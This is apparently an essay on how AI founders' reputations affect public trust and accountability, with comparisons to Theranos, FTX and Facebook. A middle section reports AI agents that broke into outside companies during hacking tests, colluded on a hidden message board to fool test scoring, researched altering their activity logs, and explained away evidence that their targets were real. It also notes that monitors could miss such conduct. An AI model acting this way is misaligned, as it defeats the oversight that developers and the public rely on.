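Opinions of a founder may affect trust more in AI than in cars, because an AI founder's honesty is relevant to whether the public can rely on his company's own safety tests, whereas Musk's politics had nothing to do with how well a Tesla drives. But the effect could also be smaller, because Musk is known to almost everyone and spent years antagonising his own customers. Gillingham and colleagues call him "an extreme example". The experiments on chief executives' statements, which measured opinions on policy directly, found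 a shift on one issue and none on the others.

### General unease about AI

Opinions of founders and trust in AI companies could be correlated because people who are uneasy about AI think less of anyone associated with it. This unease has grown. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

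Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 79% of adults under 30 do not trust businesses with AI. In CNBC's poll, 65% to 81% of a slightly wider age group did not trust the named executives. Young people were therefore about as distrustful, or slightly more so, when pollsters named no one as when they named Altman or Musk. This is the best evidence that the low ratings have little to do with the individuals.

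The distrust extends well beyond AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the percentage who distrusted each group from the percentage who trusted it. AI companies scored minus 14, better than large technology companies at minus 18 and news organisations at minus 22. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), also by Generation Lab, 36% of young adults trusted neither political party to bring down the cost of living, a larger share than trusted either one.

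Amodei offered the same explanation in August 2026, days after the CNBC poll appeared. In a post quoted by Common Dreams (2026), he described the public's negative view of AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes that "go back decades". The surveys partly support this explanation, though it is convenient for a chief executive because it makes his own conduct a minor factor.

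General unease does not explain differences between people or between companies, such as why Anthropic ranks 53 places above OpenAI, or why Democrats turned against Musk while Republicans warmed to him. Common Dreams also quotes Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, who argued that Zuckerberg's promises about AI would fail to persuade a public that had already lived with Facebook. Most plausibly, unease keeps ratings low for the whole industry, and the actions of each founder or company move their own rating up or down from there.

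Founders may also add to the unease. Axios attributes some of Americans' apprehension to AI executives' own predictions of job losses, and in Gallup's survey 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years. Slingshot Strategies told its respondents that "an AI executive" had said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and 48% expressed fear or firm opposition. The question did not name the executive, so a founder's forecast could reduce trust in every AI company, even among people who do not know his name. However, the poll had no comparison group that heard no forecast, so some of these respondents may already have been just as worried.

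## Who speaks for an AI company after a safety incident

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In each case, a developer or its contractor had been testing the model's hacking skills on what was meant to be a practice target. The four companies had to explain similar failures within about nine weeks. Their leaders ranged from Altman and Zuckerberg, two of the best-known men in the industry, to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had run Google DeepMind only since August.

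The table shows how the news became public. A transcript is a record of everything a model did and wrote during a test. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Company | Who spoke first | Form of the company's first account | What outsiders could check | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim, on 16 July | Unsigned post on 21 July, and a social media statement by Altman | Hugging Face's 23-page report, METR's investigation, OpenAI's technical report | OpenAI paused some training, restricted network access and centralised its incident response |
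| Anthropic | Anthropic, on 30 July | Unsigned post | One full transcript and a longer assessment in September; METR agreed to investigate | Anthropic added monitoring and set conditions for outside testing firms |
| Meta | The Information, on 5 August | Spokesperson's statement | The statement, with a fuller account promised | Unclear; Meta said it was investigating |
| Google | The Wall Street Journal, in September | Confirmation to reporters | Press reports | Unclear |

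### The first accounts

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, Hugging Face had alerted the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

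OpenAI (2026) published its account under the company's name. The only person quoted in it is Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, who thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Altman wrote separately on social media that day, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

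Two days later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, met journalists at a round table and "dodged questions" about the incident because the company was still investigating it, Fortune (2026) reported. The next day an unnamed spokesperson said that OpenAI's safety committee was overseeing a review with outside advisers, and promised a technical report. Reporters learned more from the spokesperson than from Brockman, a founder. Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was much more forthcoming. He called for "radical transparency" and wanted the details of the attack released for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

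OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have heard of the incidents if Anthropic had kept quiet. A spokesperson declined to name the victims, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

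Meta and Google spoke after reporters had found out about the incidents. The Information broke the Meta story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A Meta spokesperson confirmed it the same day and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the firm that ran the test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models broke out. Anthropic attributed part of the error to a misunderstanding between the two firms, but wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, on National Public Radio, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

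Google's models had broken into three companies in May, again during a test by Irregular. Google learned of it at the end of July and decided that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). That decision depends partly on how the law defines a reportable incident. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Journal's report. In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet "for months", though Google confirmed the break-ins about seven weeks after learning of them.

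Press coverage almost certainly affected when people heard about Google's incidents, and probably Meta's too, although Meta may have been preparing its own announcement. In both cases the influential stories were exclusives about the company's conduct, and they would have had the same effect if nobody had heard of Zuckerberg or Pichai.

Famous founders did not always speak for their companies either. Altman posted a statement, but Meta, whose founder is at least as well known, used a spokesperson. Four companies are too few to support a general rule. Legal advice may also have mattered more than fame, since an executive's remarks about an open investigation can end up in court.

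Anthropic gave another reason for keeping individuals out of its account, describing its approach as "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". Engineers write a postmortem after a failure, and in a blameless one they look for what allowed the mistake to happen, not who made it, because staff who fear punishment tend to hide their errors. A founder-centred narrative starts with who was responsible. The blameless method suits a misconfigured test very well, but it can let leaders off too lightly, because the report may leave out the decision about how much time and money to spend on checking Irregular's work.

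### What research says about sending the boss

Public relations researchers have long argued over whether the chief executive should speak in a crisis. The best-known theory, Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, holds that the more responsibility people attribute to a company, the more it must do to repair its reputation. For an accident, an explanation may be enough, but a failure the company could have prevented calls for an apology and compensation. A chief executive who appears in person signals that the company takes the matter seriously, but also ties the company's reputation to their own performance.

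Leanne ten Brinke and Gabrielle Adams tested part of this in 2015 by comparing business leaders' facial expressions in videos of public apologies with how their companies' shares performed. Investors reacted badly when the leader smiled while apologising. The study was observational, so leaders who smiled may also have been running companies that handled the crisis worse in other ways. The result suggests that appearing in person can hurt as well as help. It is weak evidence about Altman's statement, which he made in writing when OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

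Disclosing an incident before anyone else does may matter more than the choice of spokesperson. In a 2005 experiment, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered a company more credible if they learned about its crisis from the company itself rather than from someone else. By that standard, Anthropic handled its disclosure best and Google worst.

All of this research measures how a company looks after an incident. For AI governance, it would be more useful to know whether the company became safer. A good apology could even hinder that by reducing the pressure from customers and officials to improve. Altman's second place in the August trust poll suggests that the incident did little harm to his own standing.

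### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's first account was incomplete. In July it wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. On 5 August, OpenAI's researchers added that the models had used an internal messaging board to help each other without the company's knowledge (Fortune, 2026).

Outside investigators then gave a different account of the motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system, and less to steal the answers. Some also researched how to alter the records of what they had done. This is more worrying than looking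 up the answers, because developers rely on those records to find out what their models are doing.

METR worked under conditions that OpenAI largely set. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from their review. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

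METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this affected some judgements in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not face this pressure when it investigates an air crash, because it can compel an airline to hand over evidence, and it publishes its own findings. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that companies should systematically log cases of misbehaviour by AI agents, and that independent researchers should investigate the serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

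Anthropic also had to correct itself. In July it judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the models behave as intended). It reasoned that the models had sincerely believed real companies were part of the exercise because they had been told they had no internet access.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real, and had acted recklessly. The researchers regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

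The same mistake is possible with chief executives. Even if Amodei had been completely honest in a July interview, he could only have passed on what his researchers thought at the time. They changed their minds after further work on the transcripts. Preparing for an outside review also helped, because Anthropic came across a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

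One weakness of that search is that Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to look for misconduct by its models. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless. However, the search did find all four known incidents again, and Anthropic published the full transcript of the worst one, so anyone can check Anthropic's conclusions against the evidence.

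Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes the company made, including more thorough monitoring and requirements that outside firms must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's technical report ends with a plan to restrict network access across its research systems, monitor its models' reasoning more closely and centralise its response to incidents. On 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

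### Pauses by the company, calls by the chief executives

OpenAI paused part of its work twice. The first pause became public on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules on dangerous capabilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

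Editors treated OpenAI's pause of some AI training as the company's decision. Time ran *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), ABC News ran *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), and SiliconANGLE ran *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026). Time and ABC News both used a photograph of Altman, but neither named him in the headline.

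Less than four weeks later, the same site published *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), and the news was now about people. News had emerged on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The next day Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). National Public Radio ran an almost identical headline, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, but in the article Huo (2026) called the two men "the latest to urge caution" and also interviewed researchers who thought safety was falling behind.

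Coverage differed between August and September mostly because the events were different. In August a company published a decision, and in September two chief executives gave opinions. Reporters who put Amodei in the headline were accurately describing who had spoken.

Even so, the September headlines hid how much of the idea was already company policy. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to slow AI down if necessary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed their letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* said "The names are the story" and listed Amodei and several chief scientists. The official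 endorsements were arguably bigger news for legislators, because they commit the companies to a position regardless of who runs them.

OpenAI began its second pause because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, though a reader of the September coverage might have assumed that Altman's remarks led to it. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both the training and the evaluation of the company's most capable models. Altman's remarks may have made the decision easier inside the company, or he may have made them because his staff were already worried. Internal messages from those weeks would help to settle this.

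A company rule, unlike a chief executive's personal call, can still apply after he changes his mind. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but that request did not bind him when he opposed such approval two years later. Since the summer, OpenAI has put more of its caution into writing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. The fullest account of its precautions is *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

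OpenAI wrote these rules and can rewrite them, as it did with its older ones in August. The safety committee's power to block a release is harder to change because it is based on an agreement with California's Attorney General. Reporters could make this difference clear by asking who can waive a rule and who would find out.

Companies themselves blur the line between a founder's opinion and the company's position. Altman, Brockman and OpenAI jointly signed a later post that proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The founders' names draw attention to the proposal, and OpenAI's signature makes it an official position. The post did not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer could show that it was safe to go past it.

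### How officials responded

On 7 August, two days after Meta's confirmation, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter to "Mr. Mark Zuckerberg". Her 18 questions have almost nothing to do with him. She asked how Meta had isolated the model, when it had noticed the attack, whom it had told, and what it had changed since. She came closest to individual responsibility when she asked who at Meta may approve a test with weakened safeguards. Senators address letters to chief executives by convention, so that someone is responsible for making sure the company replies.

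The letter is also unusually good evidence of how press coverage reached an official, because the senator cited articles by Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC. All three headlines were about Meta or its model. In this case at least, coverage that did not centre on a founder informed a senator quickly and led to detailed questions. We can't tell from the letter what she would have asked after reading a profile of Zuckerberg. Her staff were also probably following the subject already, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their incidents in the previous two weeks or so.

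State legislators also wrote about the industry as a whole. On 3 September the main sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They worried that researchers might be unable to stop models from going rogue, a problem that would be just as serious under a more trustworthy chief executive.

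California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. To prove this, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew about their models and how they protected the test, but it could in principle win without a finding about Altman's character. In Musk's suit, by contrast, the lawyers spent much of three weeks on whether Altman was a liar.

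The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in seeking answers from individuals. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible breaches of consumer protection law. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These demands don't mean that the executives are accused of wrongdoing. A company can testify only through people, and an executive under oath can't refer an awkward question to the press office. Brockman in effect did so in July.

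Neither case shows that news about founders influenced the authorities. The commission began its inquiry in the summer, when several companies were admitting to break-ins, and those incidents are enough to explain its interest. Its first widely reported demands for testimony went to Anthropic, whereas an inquiry driven by fame would probably have concentrated on Altman.

### The attacks on Altman's home

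Being the public face of a company also brings physical danger that no communications plan can remove. Altman's house was attacked with a Molotov cocktail on 10 April 2026 and attacked again that month. Both attacks came three months before the Hugging Face incident, so anger about that incident played no part.

The first attack came four days after The New Yorker's investigation, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Altman had been in the news almost constantly for more than three years, so any attack on him would have come soon after some article. An attacker could also have chosen him simply because he runs the company that makes ChatGPT.

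The danger to Altman is still a reason for the press and AI companies to be careful about how much of a company's conduct they attribute to one man. Other people could do more of the talking after an incident. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has publicly urged "extreme caution" about rapid progress in AI, and Zico Kolter's committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face attack. Both would have been better placed than Altman to explain what went wrong, though they would have taken on some of his risk.

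## Earlier cases: Theranos, FTX and Facebook

Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos, Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook were famous founders whose companies were hard for outsiders to inspect. Theranos tested blood, and FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. Juries convicted Holmes and Bankman-Fried of fraud. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is still one of the world's largest companies. Courts and regulators have made much of the evidence public, so readers can check what directors and officials did while the coverage was favourable, and who discovered the problems.

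### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 after leaving college in her second year. She claimed it could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger prick. Inc. magazine profiled her as "The Lifesaver" in 2006, according to a log of press coverage on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2014). The company mostly avoided publicity until September 2013, when it began collecting blood at Walgreens pharmacies. The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages, Wired and Fortune then published admiring interviews, and Forbes, Fortune and Inc. put Holmes on their covers. Private investors eventually valued the company at $9 billion, as Axios' *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"* (2018) reported.

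Holmes was easy to write about. She wore black turtlenecks, and reporters compared her to Steve Jobs. Hayward, whose model explains how the press creates celebrity CEOs, said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Celebrity CEOs Might Be Hazardous To Firms' Health Says CU-Boulder Professor* that eccentric public behaviour makes it easier for journalists to credit a firm's actions to its chief executive. His example was Richard Branson of Virgin, who wore a bridal gown to launch a range of wedding products.

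Fortune's June 2014 cover story reported that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe. According to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018), the company never ran more than 12 tests on its own analyser. It ran another 50 to 60 on other manufacturers' machines that it had modified, and did the rest much as any other laboratory would.

Roger Parloff, who wrote the cover story, later went back through his notes to find out how he had got it wrong. In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) recalls counting 214 tests on the company's menu and assuming that they all ran on its own devices. He had heard that some customers were having blood drawn with a needle, and asked Holmes why. She said it helped the company cope with the volume of samples. When he asked how, he was told only that his question was getting into trade secrets. He left these exchanges out of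 the article. Theranos had also shown him what looked like validation studies, but he lacked the expertise to judge them.

*Indictment of Theranos executives offers lessons for journalists*, published by the Association of Health Care Journalists, reports an argument by Benjamin Mazer, then a junior doctor in pathology at Yale, that coverage would have been more sceptical if journalists had consulted pathologists. Journalists needed little expertise to notice one warning sign, which Ioannidis (2015) pointed out in *Stealth research*. Theranos had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, Fortune and Forbes but not in the peer-reviewed medical literature. Ioannidis's search in January 2015 found only two papers co-written by Theranos employees, and neither was relevant.

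Theranos's directors were no better placed to judge the technology, as few of them knew much about laboratory testing. They included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger; a former defence secretary, William Perry; and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. They also could not have removed Holmes against her will, because from 2013 her shares carried 100 votes each, according to *Bad Blood*, a 2018 book by the Journal reporter John Carreyrou. A teaching case, *Theranos*, quotes Carreyrou calling the affair one of the "most epic failures in corporate governance".

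Fame cannot explain most of the directors' failure, because much of it happened before Holmes was famous. Carreyrou writes that in 2008, when few people had heard of her, an earlier board decided to replace Holmes and then let her talk it out of the decision. Walgreens signed its contract in 2010 and Shultz joined the board in 2011, both before she appeared on magazine covers.

The coverage probably had more influence on investors, who put more than $700 million into Theranos between late 2013 and 2015. The SEC alleged that the company gave some of them misleading articles, and that its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, discussed the Fortune story with investors without correcting it. When Holmes's trial opened, prosecutors also pointed to her use of the press (AHCJ, 2021).

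But investors had other reasons to believe her. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on her appeal, *United States v. Holmes* (2025), Holmes had put drug companies' logos on favourable reports about her technology without their permission. Theranos also staged demonstrations in which its device ran an empty program while staff tested some of the visitors' blood on other machines. Daniel Mosley, one of the investors the jury found she had defrauded, was a lawyer who had heard about Theranos from Kissinger, one of its directors. A director's recommendation may have been more persuasive than a magazine cover.

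A friendly New Yorker profile also helped to expose the fraud. In December 2014 the magazine called Holmes's description of her process "comically vague", and the passage puzzled Carreyrou. Soon afterwards a Missouri pathologist, Adam Clapper, told him about growing doubts among specialists, according to Dark Daily, a news service for clinical laboratories. Carreyrou then found former employees willing to talk, including Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had complained to New York state officials under a false name in 2014. The Journal published his report on 15 October 2015.

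Inspectors were already examining Theranos by then. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, had written to the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced in September and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". That same month, a Food and Drug Administration official objected to the company's tiny blood container, and Theranos stopped using its own methods for every test except possibly one. According to Parloff, this became public only about a day after the Journal's report. The inspections might have ended the finger-prick business without the article, but patients and investors would have found out later.

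In 2016 regulators barred Holmes for two years from running a laboratory, and Theranos closed its laboratories. In March 2018 she settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), she paid a $500,000 penalty, gave up her voting control and accepted a ten-year ban from running public companies. Theranos dissolved in September 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three other counts. The judge sentenced her to 11 years and 3 months in prison and ordered her and Balwani, whom another jury convicted, to repay $452 million. Her appeal failed in February 2025, and her release date is in February 2030, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will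 transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

### FTX

*How Elizabeth Holmes soured the media on Silicon Valley* (Roush, 2021) quotes The New York Times' judgement that Holmes's exposure ended a decade of largely positive technology coverage. The treatment of Bankman-Fried, who co-founded FTX in 2019, suggests that some editors had not changed their habits. As FTX grew into the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, Forbes put him on its cover in October 2021, and Fortune did the same in August 2022, asking whether he was the next Warren Buffett. Reporters dwelt on his shorts, his uncombed hair and his plan to give his fortune away. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested about $214 million, published a long profile that described him playing a video game while he pitched to its partners.

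FTX paid for some of the attention it received, advertising during the Super Bowl and hiring the quarterback Tom Brady to endorse it. Bankman-Fried also invested in the news site Semafor, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, secretly lent $43 million to the chief executive of The Block, a site that covered cryptocurrency. The Block's staff learnt about the loans after FTX collapsed.

Bankman-Fried testified to a House committee in December 2021 and to two more committees in the first half of 2022. Tom Emmer, a Republican congressman, thanked him for explaining the safeguards at an exchange like his. The sharpest critic at the May 2022 hearing was Terry Duffy, who ran the rival exchange company CME and so had an interest in opposing FTX's plans. Bankman-Fried also supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in August 2022, which would have put much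 of the cryptocurrency market under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a smaller regulator than the SEC.

It is hard to tell how much of this welcome Bankman-Fried owed to his press coverage. He was also one of the largest political donors of the 2022 elections, and the appeals court later found that he had spent customers' money on political contributions. The committees that wanted to give the commodities regulator new powers had their own reasons, since they oversee it. The bill never became law, and it would have done little for customers of FTX's main exchange, which was based in the Bahamas and officially closed to Americans.

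FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of a leaked balance sheet from Alameda, which listed $14.6 billion in assets. The largest was about $5.8 billion in FTT, a token created by FTX, so Alameda's wealth depended on confidence in FTX. On 6 November the head of the rival exchange Binance said he would sell his company's FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX halted withdrawals on 8 November because it had already passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

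John Ray, the restructuring specialist who took over FTX, told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Unlike Theranos, FTX had no eminent directors to reassure investors, and its investors had not insisted on a real board.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) reports that the judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and everyone would eventually have been repaid. In June 2026 the appeals judges rejected this argument, saying the fraud was complete as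 soon as he moved customers' money, whatever he believed about repaying it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). Congress passed its first major cryptocurrency law in July 2025, but it covered stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady price, rather than exchanges such as FTX.

### Facebook

Facebook had a working product and made a great deal of money, so its case concerns how it treated its users. Time named Zuckerberg Person of the Year in 2010. On 17 March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on about 50 million Facebook users without their consent. Facebook later raised the figure to as many as 87 million. The newspapers' main source was Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who had kept documents.

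The Guardian had reported the main facts of the Cambridge Analytica story in December 2015. Facebook then asked the firm to delete the data but did not tell the people affected. The same facts became a scandal only after an insider spoke publicly and news coverage linked them to Trump's victory.

Zuckerberg testified before 44 senators on 10 April 2018 and a House committee the next day, for about five hours each time. He told them, "I started Facebook, I run it, and I'm responsible for what happens here." This founder-centred account of the scandal was largely accurate, because he controlled about 60% of the shareholder votes. But that control also meant that no director or shareholder could dismiss him, and accountability requires someone who can impose consequences. Each senator had five minutes, and some used them to ask how Facebook worked. The company's shares rose 4.5% on the day of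 the Senate hearing.

MediaWell, a site run by the Social Science Research Council, notes that Zuckerberg, like Altman five years later, used his hearing to call for more regulation. The hostile questions Zuckerberg faced achieved no more in Congress than the friendly ones Altman got. Senators introduced at least two privacy bills that April, but neither became law before that Congress ended.

The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, but the EU had adopted it in 2016, before the scandal. California's privacy act, passed in June 2018, came from a campaign that Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had also begun before the scandal. He gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version to voters, and the legislature acted because he agreed to withdraw it if they did. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against his proposal, but dropped its opposition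 on the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony. This is good evidence that the scandal weakened resistance to a law, but weaker evidence for the influence of founder-centred coverage, since Facebook was under pressure over its conduct as well as over Zuckerberg. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $725 million to settle users' claims.

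Zuckerberg kept control despite all this. In 2019 about 68% of the votes cast by outside investors favoured an independent chair, but his own votes defeated the proposal. He has since made his control easier to keep. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), his holding companies, which held 56.1% of the votes, approved a new class of non-voting shares by written consent on 20 October 2026, so Meta held no shareholder meeting. A committee of independent directors had recommended the plan.

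Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta and controls 61% of its votes, counting his other holdings (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). Meta can now issue nonvoting shares to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without diluting his control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg* reports that union pension funds have sued in Delaware to stop the plan. Facebook abandoned a similar plan in 2017, days before a trial.

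### Whether admiring coverage delayed discovery

Favourable coverage could plausibly delay the discovery of problems by making insiders afraid that nobody would believe them, or by making reporters and officials less inclined to ask questions. In all three cases, somebody raised the alarm well before the public noticed. Tyler Shultz complained about Theranos roughly 18 months before the Wall Street Journal's report, and The Guardian reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data more than two years before the scandal. Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement about him in 2018 and 2019.

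However, officials and managers also ignore warnings about people nobody has heard of. Holmes ran Theranos for ten years in near-obscurity, and the truth came out two years after she became famous. Her fame may have drawn scrutiny, as The New Yorker's profile did, or the fraud may have become harder to hide once Theranos began testing patients, in the same month the publicity began.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who uncovered 216 cases of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees uncovered 17% of them, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. Theranos fits this pattern closely, since former employees, a newspaper and a laboratory regulator exposed it. Gregory Miller (2006) found that the press had identified the problem early at fewer than a third of 263 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting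 fraud.

Neither study compares famous chief executives with obscure ones. A researcher could use SEC cases to check whether frauds lasted longer at companies whose leaders had received more praise, since the cases usually give a fraud's start and end dates. Size would complicate the comparison, because a large fraud attracts both magazine profiles and investigators. The results would also leave out undetected frauds.

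### Famous founders whose companies did well

People remember Theranos and FTX because they failed, and a list of failures can make an ordinary trait look dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 young companies have famous founders, and that 3% of companies in both groups are frauds. Three of the frauds will have famous founders and 27 will not. Newspapers will write about the first three, and anyone who studies only those will find a famous founder every time, even though fame made no difference. Testing whether fame matters also requires counting the famous founders who ran honest companies.

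Nobody seems to have counted how often celebrated founders turn out to be frauds, but the evidence on founders in general is favourable. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2009) found that shares in large American companies still run by their founders beat comparable investments by 8.3% a year between 1993 and 2002, and by 4.4% after he allowed for other differences between the companies. His sample makes founders look better than they are, because it leaves out those whose start-ups failed early. It also could not have included Holmes or Bankman-Fried, whose companies were never publicly listed. Malmendier and Tate's study of award-winning executives is a better guide to the effects of fame. Shares in the winners' companies did worse than those of similar executives, but the losses were ordinary ones and did not involve fraud.

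Some admired founders of apparently sound companies may also have committed fraud without being caught. In a later paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds are found in normal times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies all had to submit to a new auditor at about the same time, so more of their frauds were discovered.

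### What carries over to AI

No court has found that an AI company committed fraud, and Musk dropped his fraud claims against OpenAI before trial. The table compares the three companies with today's AI companies on four points.

| | Theranos, 2014 | FTX, 2022 | Facebook, 2018 | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
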